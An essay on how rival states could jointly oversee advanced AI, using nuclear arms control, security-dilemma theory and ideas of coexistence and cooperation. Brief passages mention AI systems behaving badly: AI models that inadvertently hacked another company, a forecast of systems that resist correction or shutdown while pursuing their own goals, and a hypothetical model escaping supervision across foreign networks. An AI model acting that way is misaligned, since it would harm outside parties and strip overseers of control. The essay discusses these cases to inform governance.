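# How Rival States Can Jointly Oversee a Powerful Technology Without Shared Values

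## Rival states, a powerful technology and no common enforcer

Joint oversight of a technology is any arrangement in which two or more states can learn about, limit or help decide what each of them does with it. Rival states are those that expect to compete for power or security and regard each other as possible enemies. Rivals sometimes oversee a technology together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties on their nuclear arsenals while each kept missiles ready to destroy the other's cities, and neither accepted the other's view of how people should be governed. Governments now face similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI).

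Two companies that distrust each other can still do business because a court will order whichever one breaks the contract to pay, and the state will collect the money. States have no authority above them to enforce their agreements.

### Anarchy

Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make them keep their promises, not that there is disorder. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a cooperative policy may bring disaster if other states do not join in, even when it would benefit everyone if they did. States know this, so they may pass up an outcome that all of them would prefer. Time makes the problem worse, because even a government that fully intends to keep its word cannot bind its successors, who may have other values or see new opportunities.

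The International Court of Justice can issue binding orders to states, but it has no direct means of enforcing them, as UN News' *International Court orders Russia to ‘immediately suspend’ military operations in Ukraine* (2022) noted. On 16 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the court voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The order was binding, according to the court's *The Court indicates provisional measures* (2022), but Russia went on fighting. Other states can take a refusal to the United Nations Security Council, but Russia holds a veto there, as The National (2022) pointed out.

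The United States had done the same in 1986, after the court ruled against it over its support for armed groups fighting the government of Nicaragua. It vetoed a draft Security Council resolution calling for "full and immediate compliance" with the judgment, as Security Council Report's *S/18428* records.

Even without a common enforcer, relations between states range from something like Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without government, a war of all against all, to something like the orderly civil society that John Locke described. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, set out to explain this range. Anarchy is present in every case, so it cannot by itself explain why states cooperate (adjust their conduct to suit each other) in some cases and not in others.

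### The security dilemma

Without an enforcer, each state has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. States rarely have options as harmless as those Jervis described within a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors.

Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy able to do that could also raid German coasts, cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin.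 Jervis agreed that Germany intended its navy as an instrument against Britain, but he thought the British overlooked how vulnerable Germany already was to the British navy.

The dilemma most affects governments that do not notice it. A government that is sure of its own good intentions, and assumes others are sure of them too, will read a rival's fear as evidence that the rival plans to attack. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that the treaty creating NATO, the Western military alliance, was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. A senator agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By this reasoning, an objection from Moscow could only be a sign of guilt.

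Awareness of the dilemma can also mislead leaders. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. The armaments of a frightened rival may look much the same from outside as those of a predatory one.

How severe the dilemma is depends largely on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans disagreed about this risk when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents held that the country had a wide enough margin of safety to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

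### What makes a technology powerful

For the purposes of joint oversight, a technology is powerful if it can shift the balance of power between states, if harm from its accidents or misuse can cross borders, and if it is worth having. Nuclear technology and advanced AI both meet this definition, although the case for AI is more open to dispute.

AI capability rose steeply during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately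 found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power because a state that can destroy a few of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however weak its army. Whether AI could have an effect on that scale is one of the subjects of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The papers deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND had listed five national security problems that AGI might pose:

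- "wonder weapons" that appear suddenly and give a decisive advantage to whoever has them first
- a broader shift in the global balance of power
- help for non-experts who want to develop weapons of mass destruction
- artificial entities that threaten security through their own agency
- greater instability between states

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection, doubts that the first two are likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to find and destroy an enemy's weapons in a single strike, or intercept any that survived. An enormous number of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, move its forces at random or smuggle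 small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. Fearon therefore expects nuclear-armed states to remain dangerous to invade. He worries more that AGI would make biological and chemical weapons, and the means of mass subversion, available to small groups.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but it covers only part of the balance of power. It offers little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons, and a large gap in economic growth could matter a great deal even without an invasion. Karl Mueller, another contributor, observes that leaders act on what they think a technology can do. A government convinced that its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might strike first, even if Fearon is right and the rival could not have done it.

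When a powerful technology causes harm through accident or misuse, the harm also spreads beyond the state that developed it. Radioactive fallout from the 1986 reactor accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reached much of Europe. AI has caused nothing comparable, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Such attacks travel over computer networks, so a victim in another country would have been no better protected.

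Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes larger dangers. Terrorists might use AI to develop a biological weapon. Developers might lose the ability to correct or shut down a system that pursues goals of its own. Two countries' automated military systems might react to each other so fast that a war begins before any human understands what is happening. Brundage calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. These are forecasts, and their likelihood is disputed, but each event would also put people outside the responsible country at risk.

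States lose more by giving up a dangerous technology if it is also useful. Nuclear technology is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Uranium enriched to a low level fuels power stations, and uranium enriched much further can go into a bomb. AI is more thoroughly dual use, since the same model may write business software and search for flaws in an enemy's networks. States therefore have a lot to lose by abstaining, and more if a rival carries on. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing development of the most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable, he replied that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. Even when an agreement would benefit both sides, neither can be sure that the other will honour it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance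 Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma.

### States A and B

Two imaginary states, A and B, each have ten large data centres full of specialised chips, where companies and government agencies train and run advanced AI models. The two states have opposed political systems, and each regards the other's as unjust. Either could do the other terrible damage in a war.

Suppose A trains a model to find weaknesses in the software of its own electricity grid, so that engineers can repair them before an attack. A model with that skill can find weaknesses in B's grid too. B can see A's new buildings, chip purchases and rising demand for power, but not what happens inside the data centres, so it begins a bigger project to avoid falling behind. A, knowing that its own project was defensive, concludes that B must have been planning an attack all along. The two are now in a race that neither wanted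 and no court can stop, and both have a reason to skip safety tests that would slow them down. Brundage expects this kind of corner-cutting from fierce competition.

### Regimes

A and B might try to escape this position by making a deal. For the deal to last, they will need a regime, meaning the rules, procedures and bodies that states accept on one issue. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard academic definition, in which a regime consists of four things "around which actors' expectations converge". Principles are beliefs about how the world works and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions for states. Decision-making procedures are the accepted ways of reaching collective choices.

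The regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, rests on the principle that nuclear war becomes more likely as more states acquire the bomb. Its central norm is that states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them. Its rules require those states to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors, and its procedures determine who decides whether a state has broken its obligations.

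A regime is more than a single bargain. If A and B exchange lists of their data centres once, they have made an agreement. It begins to become a regime when they exchange lists every year, have a settled way of raising questions about them, and each keeps disclosing because it expects the other to do the same. Restraint alone does not make a regime. In the Korean War, both sides avoided bombing certain enemy sanctuaries, but Jervis, whom Krasner cites, denied that this was a regime, because the restraint depended on short-term calculations and changed with them.

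A regime can survive violations of its rules. Governments have long sent spies abroad disguised as diplomats, which weakens the regime that protects foreign envoys. But they do it in secret, so they don't challenge the principle that envoys should be protected. Krasner saw a much graver threat when groups with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats in Iran, because Iran was openly rejecting that principle.

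Some scholars think the whole concept of a regime is misleading. Susan Strange objected that talk of regimes obscures the power and interests that drive events, and that regimes are easily upset once the balance of bargaining power or the states' view of their interests changes. Most contributors to the volume Krasner edited accepted that states seek power under anarchy, but held that regimes can still affect how states behave where acting separately would leave them all worse off. They saw no room for a regime where a state cares only about widening its lead over another, and Jervis noted how few regimes exist in security. The way to test Strange's claim is to look for regimes that kept restraining states after the interests behind them had shifted.

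### Information, limits and control

Joint oversight has three degrees: rivals may share information, accept limits on their conduct or share control.

Sharing information means that each state tells the other something it would not otherwise know, or would learn too late. A might warn B that one of its models has escaped supervision and is spreading through foreign networks. Both states remain free to build whatever they like. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported one example, the September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Some of Brundage's proposals also involve sharing information, such as notice before the release of a major new model and visits to each other's research facilities.

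With limits, each state accepts restrictions on its own activity. A and B might cap the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or require certain safety tests before any run above a threshold. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse give both as examples of what a future agreement could contain. Below the cap, A still makes all its own decisions, and its own staff run its data centres.

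Sharing control goes further, because it gives each state a part in the other's decisions. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a design for AI chips with built-in rules that would block forbidden computations. A quorum of authorised parties, perhaps representatives appointed to an international body, would have to sign any change to the rules. If A and B both had to sign, A could not loosen the rules on chips in its own data centres without B's consent. A facility that the two states own and run together would be a stronger form of shared control.

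States can combine these degrees or adopt one alone. A limit normally comes with some information so that each side can check on the other. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Control is usually the hardest degree for a state to accept, because it lets a possible enemy block something the state may one day consider vital. Either of the other two can be harder to accept than the other, depending on the case. A might readily accept a ban on a weapons test that B can observe by satellite, but still refuse to show B the inner workings of its newest model.

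## Coexistence, peace and cooperation

Whether rivals share information, accept limits or share control, they need to be on some kind of terms with each other. Governments and scholars describe those terms as coexistence, peace or cooperation, and often speak as if all three lay on one scale running from hostile to friendly. But states have cooperated in the middle of a war, and others live in complete peace without cooperating at all. The words have separate meanings:

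- Coexistence means that each state accepts that the other will go on existing with its own system, and keeps the rivalry short of war.
- Negative peace is the absence of war, whatever the reason for it.
- Stable peace is a relation in which neither state plans for or expects war with the other.
- Cooperation means that states change their conduct to suit each other through negotiation, because their aims do not already fit.

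Coexistence and stable peace both include negative peace by definition. Otherwise, two states can have any one of these relations without the others.

### The Five Principles

The best-known rules of coexistence came out of talks between China and India over Tibet, which began in December 1953. The two governments agreed on five: respect for each other's territory and sovereignty, no aggression, no interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They included these rules, which became known as the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, in their 1954 agreement on Tibet. The principles mostly restrict what states may do to each other. Only the fourth suggests cooperation, and it doesn't specify what kind.

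India and China both endorsed the principles, but fought a war over their Himalayan border in 1962. The principles also did not settle who was entitled to their protection. In 1955 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, changed the first one from respect for "territorial sovereignty" to respect for "sovereignty and territorial integrity". According to Colville's *Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of political terms, a Chinese foreign ministry think tank explained that readers might have taken the old phrase to cover only the land that the government in Beijing then controlled, which excluded Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. A government can therefore offer coexistence to every state it recognises while withholding it from a neighbour it regards as part of its own country.

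### Khrushchev and Kennan

In October 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explained his idea of coexistence to American readers in *Foreign Affairs*. *On peaceful coexistence* (Khrushchev, 1959) compares states to neighbours. You may dislike your neighbour, and you don't have to visit him, but neither of you wants to move, and you cannot make his life so unpleasant that he leaves for Mars or Venus. He argued that in the age of the hydrogen bomb, the only alternative to getting along was a catastrophic war.

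Khrushchev first called on states to reject war as a way to settle disputes. He also said they must respect each other's territory, not meddle in each other's affairs to change a system of government or a way of life, and deal with each other as equals and for mutual benefit. In his view, this last duty called for trade without restrictions.

None of this required either side to think well of the other's system. Khrushchev was confident that communism would replace capitalism everywhere, just as he thought capitalism had replaced feudalism. Speaking on Soviet radio and television that August, US Vice President Richard Nixon had suggested that this expectation contradicted peaceful coexistence, and pointed to factory slogans urging workers to hasten the victory of communism by producing more. Khrushchev replied that Nixon was confusing a struggle between ideologies with relations between states.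 Each side could go on predicting the other's defeat, as long as it tried to win by raising living standards and not by force. Accepting a rival's existence, in this sense, means deciding how to behave towards it, without necessarily believing that it will last for ever.

George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, replied in the same journal three months later with *Peaceful Coexistence* (Kennan, 1960). He agreed that opposed ideologies were no obstacle to coexistence. Tsarist Russia and the United States had held sharply different political ideas, yet they had coexisted for more than a hundred years without fighting. He thought most people in the West regarded the Soviet system inside Russia as Russia's own business.

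Kennan objected that Khrushchev's definition of peaceful coexistence left out how communists had come to power in Eastern Europe. After 1944, disciplined communist minorities trained by Moscow had taken over one state after another, with Soviet troops in the country or close by. Kennan suspected that Khrushchev wanted the West to treat the whole region as closed to discussion. If Moscow could gain control of these peoples without an open invasion, Kennan asked, how many others could it subdue while keeping to the letter of peaceful coexistence?

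He added that Khrushchev might be sincere. But he rejected the claim that the Soviet state had favoured coexistence from the beginning, quoting Lenin's call in October 1918 for Russian workers to prepare for sacrifices on behalf of a workers' revolution abroad. The CIA's *Comments on Khrushchev's Article in Foreign Affairs* (1959) was less generous, calling the essay an almost classic example of a "double track" approach because Khrushchev had left out the subversive work of the international communist movement.

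Kennan made the stronger argument about history, but both men thought that states with opposed systems could live side by side. They disagreed mainly about which territory each side had agreed to leave alone, and about whether backing a friendly party in a third country counted as interference. Rivals that accept coexistence in general can still fight over such questions.

### Rules of abstention and rules for common tasks

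Lawyers also argued over the phrase. The International Law Association, a private body of legal scholars, put the legal aspects of peaceful coexistence on its agenda in 1956 and dropped the term at a meeting in Tokyo in August 1964. *Co-existence Law Bows Out* (1965), an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, set out the complaints that led to the decision. The association's American members thought the phrase hopelessly obscure. It had appeared in the treaty on Tibet and in the programme of the Soviet Communist Party, and South Africa had used it to describe the purpose of apartheid. Many delegates also worried that by using the slogan, the association would seem to endorse the foreign policy of one group of states.

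Their other complaint was that "coexistence" suggested an armistice, a pause before one system destroyed the other. The Soviet member of the committee insisted that coexistence called for active efforts to cooperate for lasting peace. He failed to convince his Western colleagues, who distinguished a long armistice that both sides work to maintain from a mutual tolerance that ends the struggle.

The lawyers were right that the term was vague and politically loaded. The charge that it meant only an armistice is less damaging than they supposed, at least for joint oversight, because rivals who work hard to maintain an armistice for decades have time to cooperate on many things.

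Wolfgang Friedmann, a law professor at Columbia University, took a calmer view of the term in *The Changing Structure of International Law* (1964). He thought the diplomacy of coexistence continued classical international law, which had developed to regulate conflict between a small number of states. He called this classical law the law of coexistence. It requires states to abstain from certain acts, such as invading another state, arresting its ambassador or stopping its ships on the open sea. He also saw a newer law of cooperation, with rules for common tasks such as carrying international mail or controlling epidemics.

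The lawyers McDougal and Reisman (1965), in a review also titled *The Changing Structure of International Law*, found the contrast too loose to be of much use. They argued that Friedmann meant little more than a stalemate when he spoke of a common interest behind the law of coexistence, and that in the law of cooperation he applied the label afterwards to any area where institutions were already established. They also noted that he seemed to assume the Soviet Union used the word "coexistence" in good faith.

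Their criticism shows that Friedmann's scheme cannot predict where states will manage to work together, but the scheme still helps to sort what they promise. If states A and B, the two imaginary rivals with large data centres, promise not to sabotage each other's power grids, they have made a rule of abstention, whereas a joint programme to test models for dangerous skills is a common task. Joint oversight usually needs both. A cap on the size of a training run, for example, is a rule of abstention, but the two states must work together to organise checks that both respect it.

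### China's programme of world order

China has continued to promote peaceful coexistence since the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Between Integration and Coexistence*, Odgaard (2013) argued that peaceful coexistence had become China's alternative to the American idea of world order. The United States had tried to integrate states through alliances and institutions based on liberal values, while China worked mainly through the United Nations and defended each state's right to choose its own political system. China wanted governments to talk and coordinate their policies so that conflicting interests did not lead to war, but it did not expect them to share values.

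Odgaard's main example was the Security Council's vote on Libya in March 2011. The council voted ten to none, with five abstentions, to authorise a no-fly zone and the use of force to protect civilians from the Libyan government. China disliked the interference and preferred a peaceful settlement, but it abstained because it did not want to block a measure that the African Union and the Arab League had approved. After NATO interpreted the resolution very broadly, China became more reluctant to let such measures pass, and it vetoed a resolution that backed an Arab League plan for the Syrian president to resign.

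On this account, coexistence is a practical way for great powers with different ideas of order to handle a crisis. But Odgaard also thought China meant it to be temporary. The principles protected China from foreign threats while it built up its economy and armed forces. Once it was as powerful as the United States, it could pursue aims that were hard to reconcile with the principles, such as recovering territory it regarded as its own. This concern resembles the 1960s complaint that coexistence was only an armistice.

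Colville is even more suspicious of China's use of the phrase "peaceful coexistence", which its foreign ministry repeated in November 2024 when a reporter asked how the American election would affect relations. Colville observes that the principles behind it mean something different now that China is a superpower. Talk of mutual benefit can disguise deals in which China holds most of the power, and non-interference can become an excuse for ignoring international obligations.

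Both writers make reasonable inferences from China's conduct, but it is hard to test a forecast of what a government will want after decades of growth. Any state may want better terms as it becomes stronger, whatever its official doctrine. The possibility that a rival sees coexistence as temporary is a stronger reason to design agreements that can survive a shift in power than to refuse them, because several decades of coexistence may cover the years when a technology is most dangerous.

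### Negative, positive and stable peace

Kennan had also complained about the word "peace". He wrote that the mere absence of open fighting meant little, since there is "peace" in any well-disciplined prison. He wanted Soviet leaders to specify what sort of peace they meant, whose interests it would serve and what would have to be given up for it.

Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found the academic study of peace, gave this complaint a vocabulary in 1964. He called the absence of violence and war negative peace, and the integration of human society positive peace. In a 1969 essay he tied positive peace to social justice through the idea of structural violence, which is harm that an unequal social order causes without anyone attacking the victim. Galtung reasoned that it would be odd to call a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century violence, because nobody could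 have prevented it, but that a death from it today is violence because the world has ample medical resources. Kennan's prison has negative peace but not positive peace.

Rivals cannot make positive peace a condition of dealing with each other, though it may be a fine goal. They disagree about how people should be governed, so they disagree about which social orders are unjust. A Soviet negotiator in 1960 would have found structural violence in American capitalism, and Kennan would have found it in Poland and Hungary.

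Stable peace requires more than the absence of war but much less than justice. The economist Kenneth Boulding described it as a condition in which war is so improbable that nobody takes it into account. Kupchan (2010), in *How Enemies Become Friends*, lists its observable signs. The two states leave their common border undefended or pull their forces out of disputed areas, they have no war plans against each other, and neither minds when the other spends more on defence. They may still go to war with outsiders.

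In Kupchan's scheme, the mildest form of stable peace is rapprochement, in which two states stop seeing each other as a threat but do little together. In a security community, they also have common rules and some sense of belonging to one group. In a union, they merge. Kupchan describes rapprochement as "peaceful coexistence", but his version requires more than Khrushchev's. Khrushchev also wanted to remove the constant threat of war and to replace the arms race with economic competition, but he did not require the two sides to regard each other as harmless, and he expected their ideological struggle to continue.

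Kupchan argues that enemies reach stable peace in four phases. The first begins when a state faces more threats than it can deal with and tries to win over one adversary by giving up something it values, such as disputed land. The stronger state usually moves first, because it can withstand a rebuff and its concession is less likely to be mistaken for an act of desperation. If the adversary responds in kind, a second phase begins, in which each state comes to expect restraint from the other. In the third, trade and travel draw their societies together. In the last, politicians and citizens change the way they talk about the two countries, until friendship between them seems natural. Kupchan associates the four phases with hope, confidence, trust and solidarity, in that order.

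The political scientist David Edelstein, whose work Kupchan discusses, doubts that the process can get far. Leaders and regimes change, and a friendly government can turn hostile with little warning, so states hesitate to let down their guard however reassuring the signals are. Kupchan answers that a concession can reveal a state's intentions if it gives up so much that no state planning an attack would make it. He concludes from historical cases that this sometimes works. But he does not claim that each phase automatically leads to the next, and some pairs of states get no further than rapprochement.

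The order of the phases matters for joint oversight because trust arrives in the third phase, after the two sides have practised restraint for some time. If Kupchan is right, governments that refuse to limit a dangerous technology until they trust each other have the order backwards, since exchanging limits is one way trust begins. Even if Edelstein is right and the process stalls, the limits may still be worth having.

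### Harmony, cooperation and discord

Under the standard definition, states cooperate only when their policies would otherwise conflict. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each state pursues its own interests without considering the others, and its policies happen to help them, so nobody needs to negotiate. Discord results when states' policies get in each other's way and governments make no attempt to adjust them. Cooperation occurs when governments do adjust their policies, and each comes to see the other's policy as helping it reach its own goals.

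Trade between friendly countries shows why harmony is rare. Open markets make each country richer overall, but cheap imports hurt particular industries, whose owners and workers demand protection. Governments respond with tariffs or subsidies that push the cost onto foreigners, and foreign governments retaliate. Even friendly countries therefore have to negotiate to keep the benefits they all want from trade.

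Hostile states can still cooperate. States cooperate because their policies conflict or might conflict, and Keohane noted that threats and punishments often produce better results than persuasion and good example alone. If states A and B both guard their AI models against criminal gangs, and each is safer because the other does so, they are in harmony on that point and need no agreement unless A's precautions frighten B.

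Keohane's definition is less precise than it first appears. He wrote that cooperation requires a process of negotiation, but soon afterwards allowed that the adjustment might involve no bargaining. Graefrath and Jahn (2021), in *Conceptualizing interstate cooperation*, found that scholars had used the word for different things ever since. They argued that Keohane's account, read generously, even covers states that benefit each other by accident. Suppose two states with dirty factories each pass strict environmental laws purely to modernise their own industries, and each then suffers less from the other's pollution. Both have changed their policies and gained, but neither considered the other, so it would be strange to say that they had cooperated.

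Graefrath and Jahn proposed that states cooperate only if they intend at least not to obstruct each other's goals, though their reasons may be selfish. They distinguished three kinds of cooperation. Minimal cooperation is tacit. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union experimented with anti-satellite weapons, but neither made a sustained effort to deploy them. They had no treaty on the subject and, it seems, never discussed it in general terms. Each expected the other to match whatever it did, and each held back. Thin cooperation is explicitly negotiated, as in the 1972 treaty by which the two countries limited their missile defences. In thick cooperation, states go beyond trading favours and pursue a single shared goal as a group.

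Some scholars do not count tacit restraint as cooperation, because the parties never talk. This is a dispute about terminology, but there is a practical reason to reserve "cooperation" for negotiated adjustment when discussing joint oversight. Tacit restraint works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A satellite weapon must be tested in space, where a rival can watch from afar, but state A cannot watch the training inside state B's data centres this way. If A holds back on dangerous models and wants to know whether B has done the same, it will probably have to negotiate for B's help.

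Ian Hurd's *The case against international cooperation* (2020) raises a different worry, that scholars treat international law and institutions as cooperative almost by definition. The warning is useful because Keohane himself accepted that a dominant power can organise cooperation on its own terms, and his definition does not require the partners to gain equally. An agreement can meet that definition and still be a bad bargain for the weaker party, or harm people in countries outside it. Calling an agreement cooperative describes how it came about and leaves open whether it is fair or wise.

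### Four cases

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953, reached after two years of negotiation, ended a three-year war in which neither side had eliminated the other. The commanders of the UN forces, the North Korean army and the Chinese volunteers signed it, but South Korea, whose president had wanted to fight on, did not. The armistice drew a line across the peninsula, created a buffer zone four kilometres wide, and set up a joint military commission. It also barred both sides from adding to their armaments and assigned inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to check compliance. The arms limit and inspections were more ambitious, and they soon collapsed. The UN Command stopped the inspections in the South in 1956 and abandoned the arms limit in 1957, accusing the North of having broken it. The United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea the following year.

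The line has held despite deadly clashes, such as the North's shelling of a South Korean island in 2010. The two Koreas have occasionally worked together, but never for long, and they have not signed a peace treaty. Whether they even coexist depends on what "accepts" means. South Korea's constitution still defines its territory as the whole peninsula, and for decades the North also claimed to be the only legitimate Korean state. In practice, each has planned for a future in which the other still exists, so they coexist grudgingly, with both armies ready for war.

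Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its navy cut off Ukraine's Black Sea ports, trapping grain that many poorer countries relied on. On 22 July, in Istanbul, the two governments agreed to let food shipments leave from three of the ports. They would not sign a document with each other, so each signed the same text with Türkiye and the UN. A centre in Istanbul, staffed by all four parties, approved the ships and their routes. Inspection teams that included Russians and Ukrainians searched the vessels, partly to make sure none carried weapons to Ukraine.

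Russian missiles struck the port of Odesa the day after the Black Sea grain deal was signed. The ships sailed anyway, and they carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food before Russia withdrew in July 2023, complaining that it had not received the promised help with its own food and fertiliser exports. For that year, the two enemies cooperated closely on food shipments alone. They were neither at peace nor coexisting, because Russia was fighting to seize Ukrainian land and its president had questioned whether Ukraine was a genuine state.

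The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated more in the 1970s. In 1972 they declared in writing that there was no alternative to peaceful coexistence in the nuclear age, and signed their treaty on missile defences. In 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The same year, both countries joined 33 others at Helsinki in a pledge to respect Europe's existing frontiers. This eased the dispute over Eastern Europe that Kennan had described, but did not settle who ought to govern there. Kupchan points out that each side still kept its war plans ready, and that deterrence was the main reason they did not fight. He accepts that historians may call the period a "long peace", but denies that it was a stable peace.

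Kupchan's example of the opposite extreme is Paraguay, a landlocked country in South America, and Mauritius, an island in the Indian Ocean. War between them is unthinkable, but only because they have almost nothing to do with each other, so he leaves such pairs out of his study. They still show that stable peace can exist without negotiation or compromise.

| Case | Coexistence | Negative peace | Stable peace | Cooperation |
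|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea since the 1953 armistice | Yes, in practice | Yes, with clashes | No | Little |
| Russia and Ukraine, grain shipments, 2022–23 | No | No | No | Yes, on one matter |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1970s | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on several matters |
| Paraguay and Mauritius | Yes, with no rivalry to contain | Yes | Yes | Almost none |

The table leaves out one combination, stable peace without coexistence. The two German states came close to it in the summer of 1990, when neither expected war with the other and they were negotiating a unification that would end East Germany as a separate state. Two governments can be friendly without both of their systems surviving, and a ruling party that fears for its survival may find a friendly neighbour more threatening than a hostile one.

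### What joint oversight requires

Joint oversight needs some cooperation. If two states want to exchange lists of their data centres, they have to agree on what counts as a large data centre, how often to update the lists, and what happens when one of them doubts an entry. The cooperation can be very narrow. Russian and Ukrainian inspectors could search the same ship without agreeing on who had started the war, because they only had to agree about the cargo.

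Because a powerful technology might decide a war, each state needs some assurance that the other will leave its system standing for as long as the agreement lasts, and will not use the agreement to bring it down. If A intends to destroy B's government, a limit on AI weapons stands in A's way, and B will not hand over a list of its data centres, because A could use it as a list of targets. Enemies in the middle of a war of conquest did inspect grain ships together for almost a year without such assurance, but grain was never going to decide that war, so each side could give up a little control over it without risking defeat. The assurance needed here is a modest kind of coexistence, which allows each side to despise the other's institutions and, like Khrushchev, to look forward to their eventual collapse.

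Rival states can jointly oversee a technology without a stable peace between them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences while each was planning for a war with the other, and they did so in large part because that war was possible. States that no longer expected war would find oversight easier to arrange and might still want it to protect against accidents or terrorists, but they would no longer need it to restrain each other.

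How much coexistence rivals need also depends on what they want to do together. Even bitter enemies might warn each other that a dangerous model has escaped, because the warning gives the other side little it could use in an attack. Accepting a limit on the technology leaves a state exposed if its rival is secretly preparing to overthrow it. Shared control requires the most coexistence and is usually the hardest of the three for a state to accept.

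## Shared interests without shared values

Coexistence keeps two rivals from trying to destroy each other, but it gives them no reason to exchange secrets or limit what they build. To do either, they need a shared interest, meaning an outcome that each side prefers to no agreement, possibly for different reasons.

Interests are easy to confuse with values and purposes. A state's values are its beliefs about what is right, such as how people should be governed. Its purposes are what it wants from a particular agreement. Its interests depend on which outcomes it prefers over others. Suppose states A and B discuss a cap on the size of training runs. A believes in competitive elections and B in single-party rule, so their values differ. A wants the cap because it fears accidents, and B wants it because it expects to fall behind in an open race, so their purposes differ too. Both prefer the cap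 to no cap, which is enough to give them a shared interest in it.

### Trachtenberg's argument

Rivals with opposed world views cannot make worthwhile agreements about weapons, according to Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The author, a former senior official in the US Department of Defense, was writing about the United States, Russia and China. His argument runs roughly as follows:

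1. The United States wants to preserve the existing world order, in which states are supposed to settle conflicts through law and institutions. This is what American officials mean by "stability".
2. China and Russia want to replace that order with one that suits their authoritarian governments, and to displace the United States as the leading power.
3. They are building up their nuclear forces for this purpose.
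4. A state will not give up the means to its main goal, so neither will accept limits that really constrain its build-up.
5. If they do sign an agreement, they will use it to gain an advantage, or they will cheat.
6. Arms control that improves American security must therefore fail for as long as these goals last.

His main historical example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. American officials hoped that the Soviets would see less need for a large offensive force if American cities had no defence against it. Instead, the greatest build-up of large Soviet missiles able to destroy American weapons came after the treaty. He also repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, for example, but has no reason to want them.

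Trachtenberg wants governments to keep talking. He expects dialogue to expose more disagreements than it resolves, though, and he warns against letting it turn into negotiation.

Much of this is plausible. President Vladimir Putin has spoken of an "irreconcilable struggle" over a new world order, and states do arm for political reasons. The fourth step is the weak one. A government may want to overturn the world order and also want to avoid a nuclear war, save money, or stop a rival from deploying a weapon it cannot match. It could limit some of its forces to serve these other goals without giving up its ambitions. The fifth step has a similar gap, because an agreement that gives one side an advantage may also give the other a different one.

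The history is also less one-sided than he suggests. After 1972 the United States spent enormous sums on accurate missiles and new bombers that could threaten Soviet forces, as Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. Both countries accepted limits on the number of weapons and then competed on their quality. The treaty's supporters had reason to be disappointed, but this competition does not show that either country would have built less without the treaty.

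### A war that neither side wants

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, a short book that influenced the new Kennedy administration. They thought nuclear weapons, by their nature, might lead to a war that neither superpower wanted. "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology," they wrote, in a passage that Gavin quotes.

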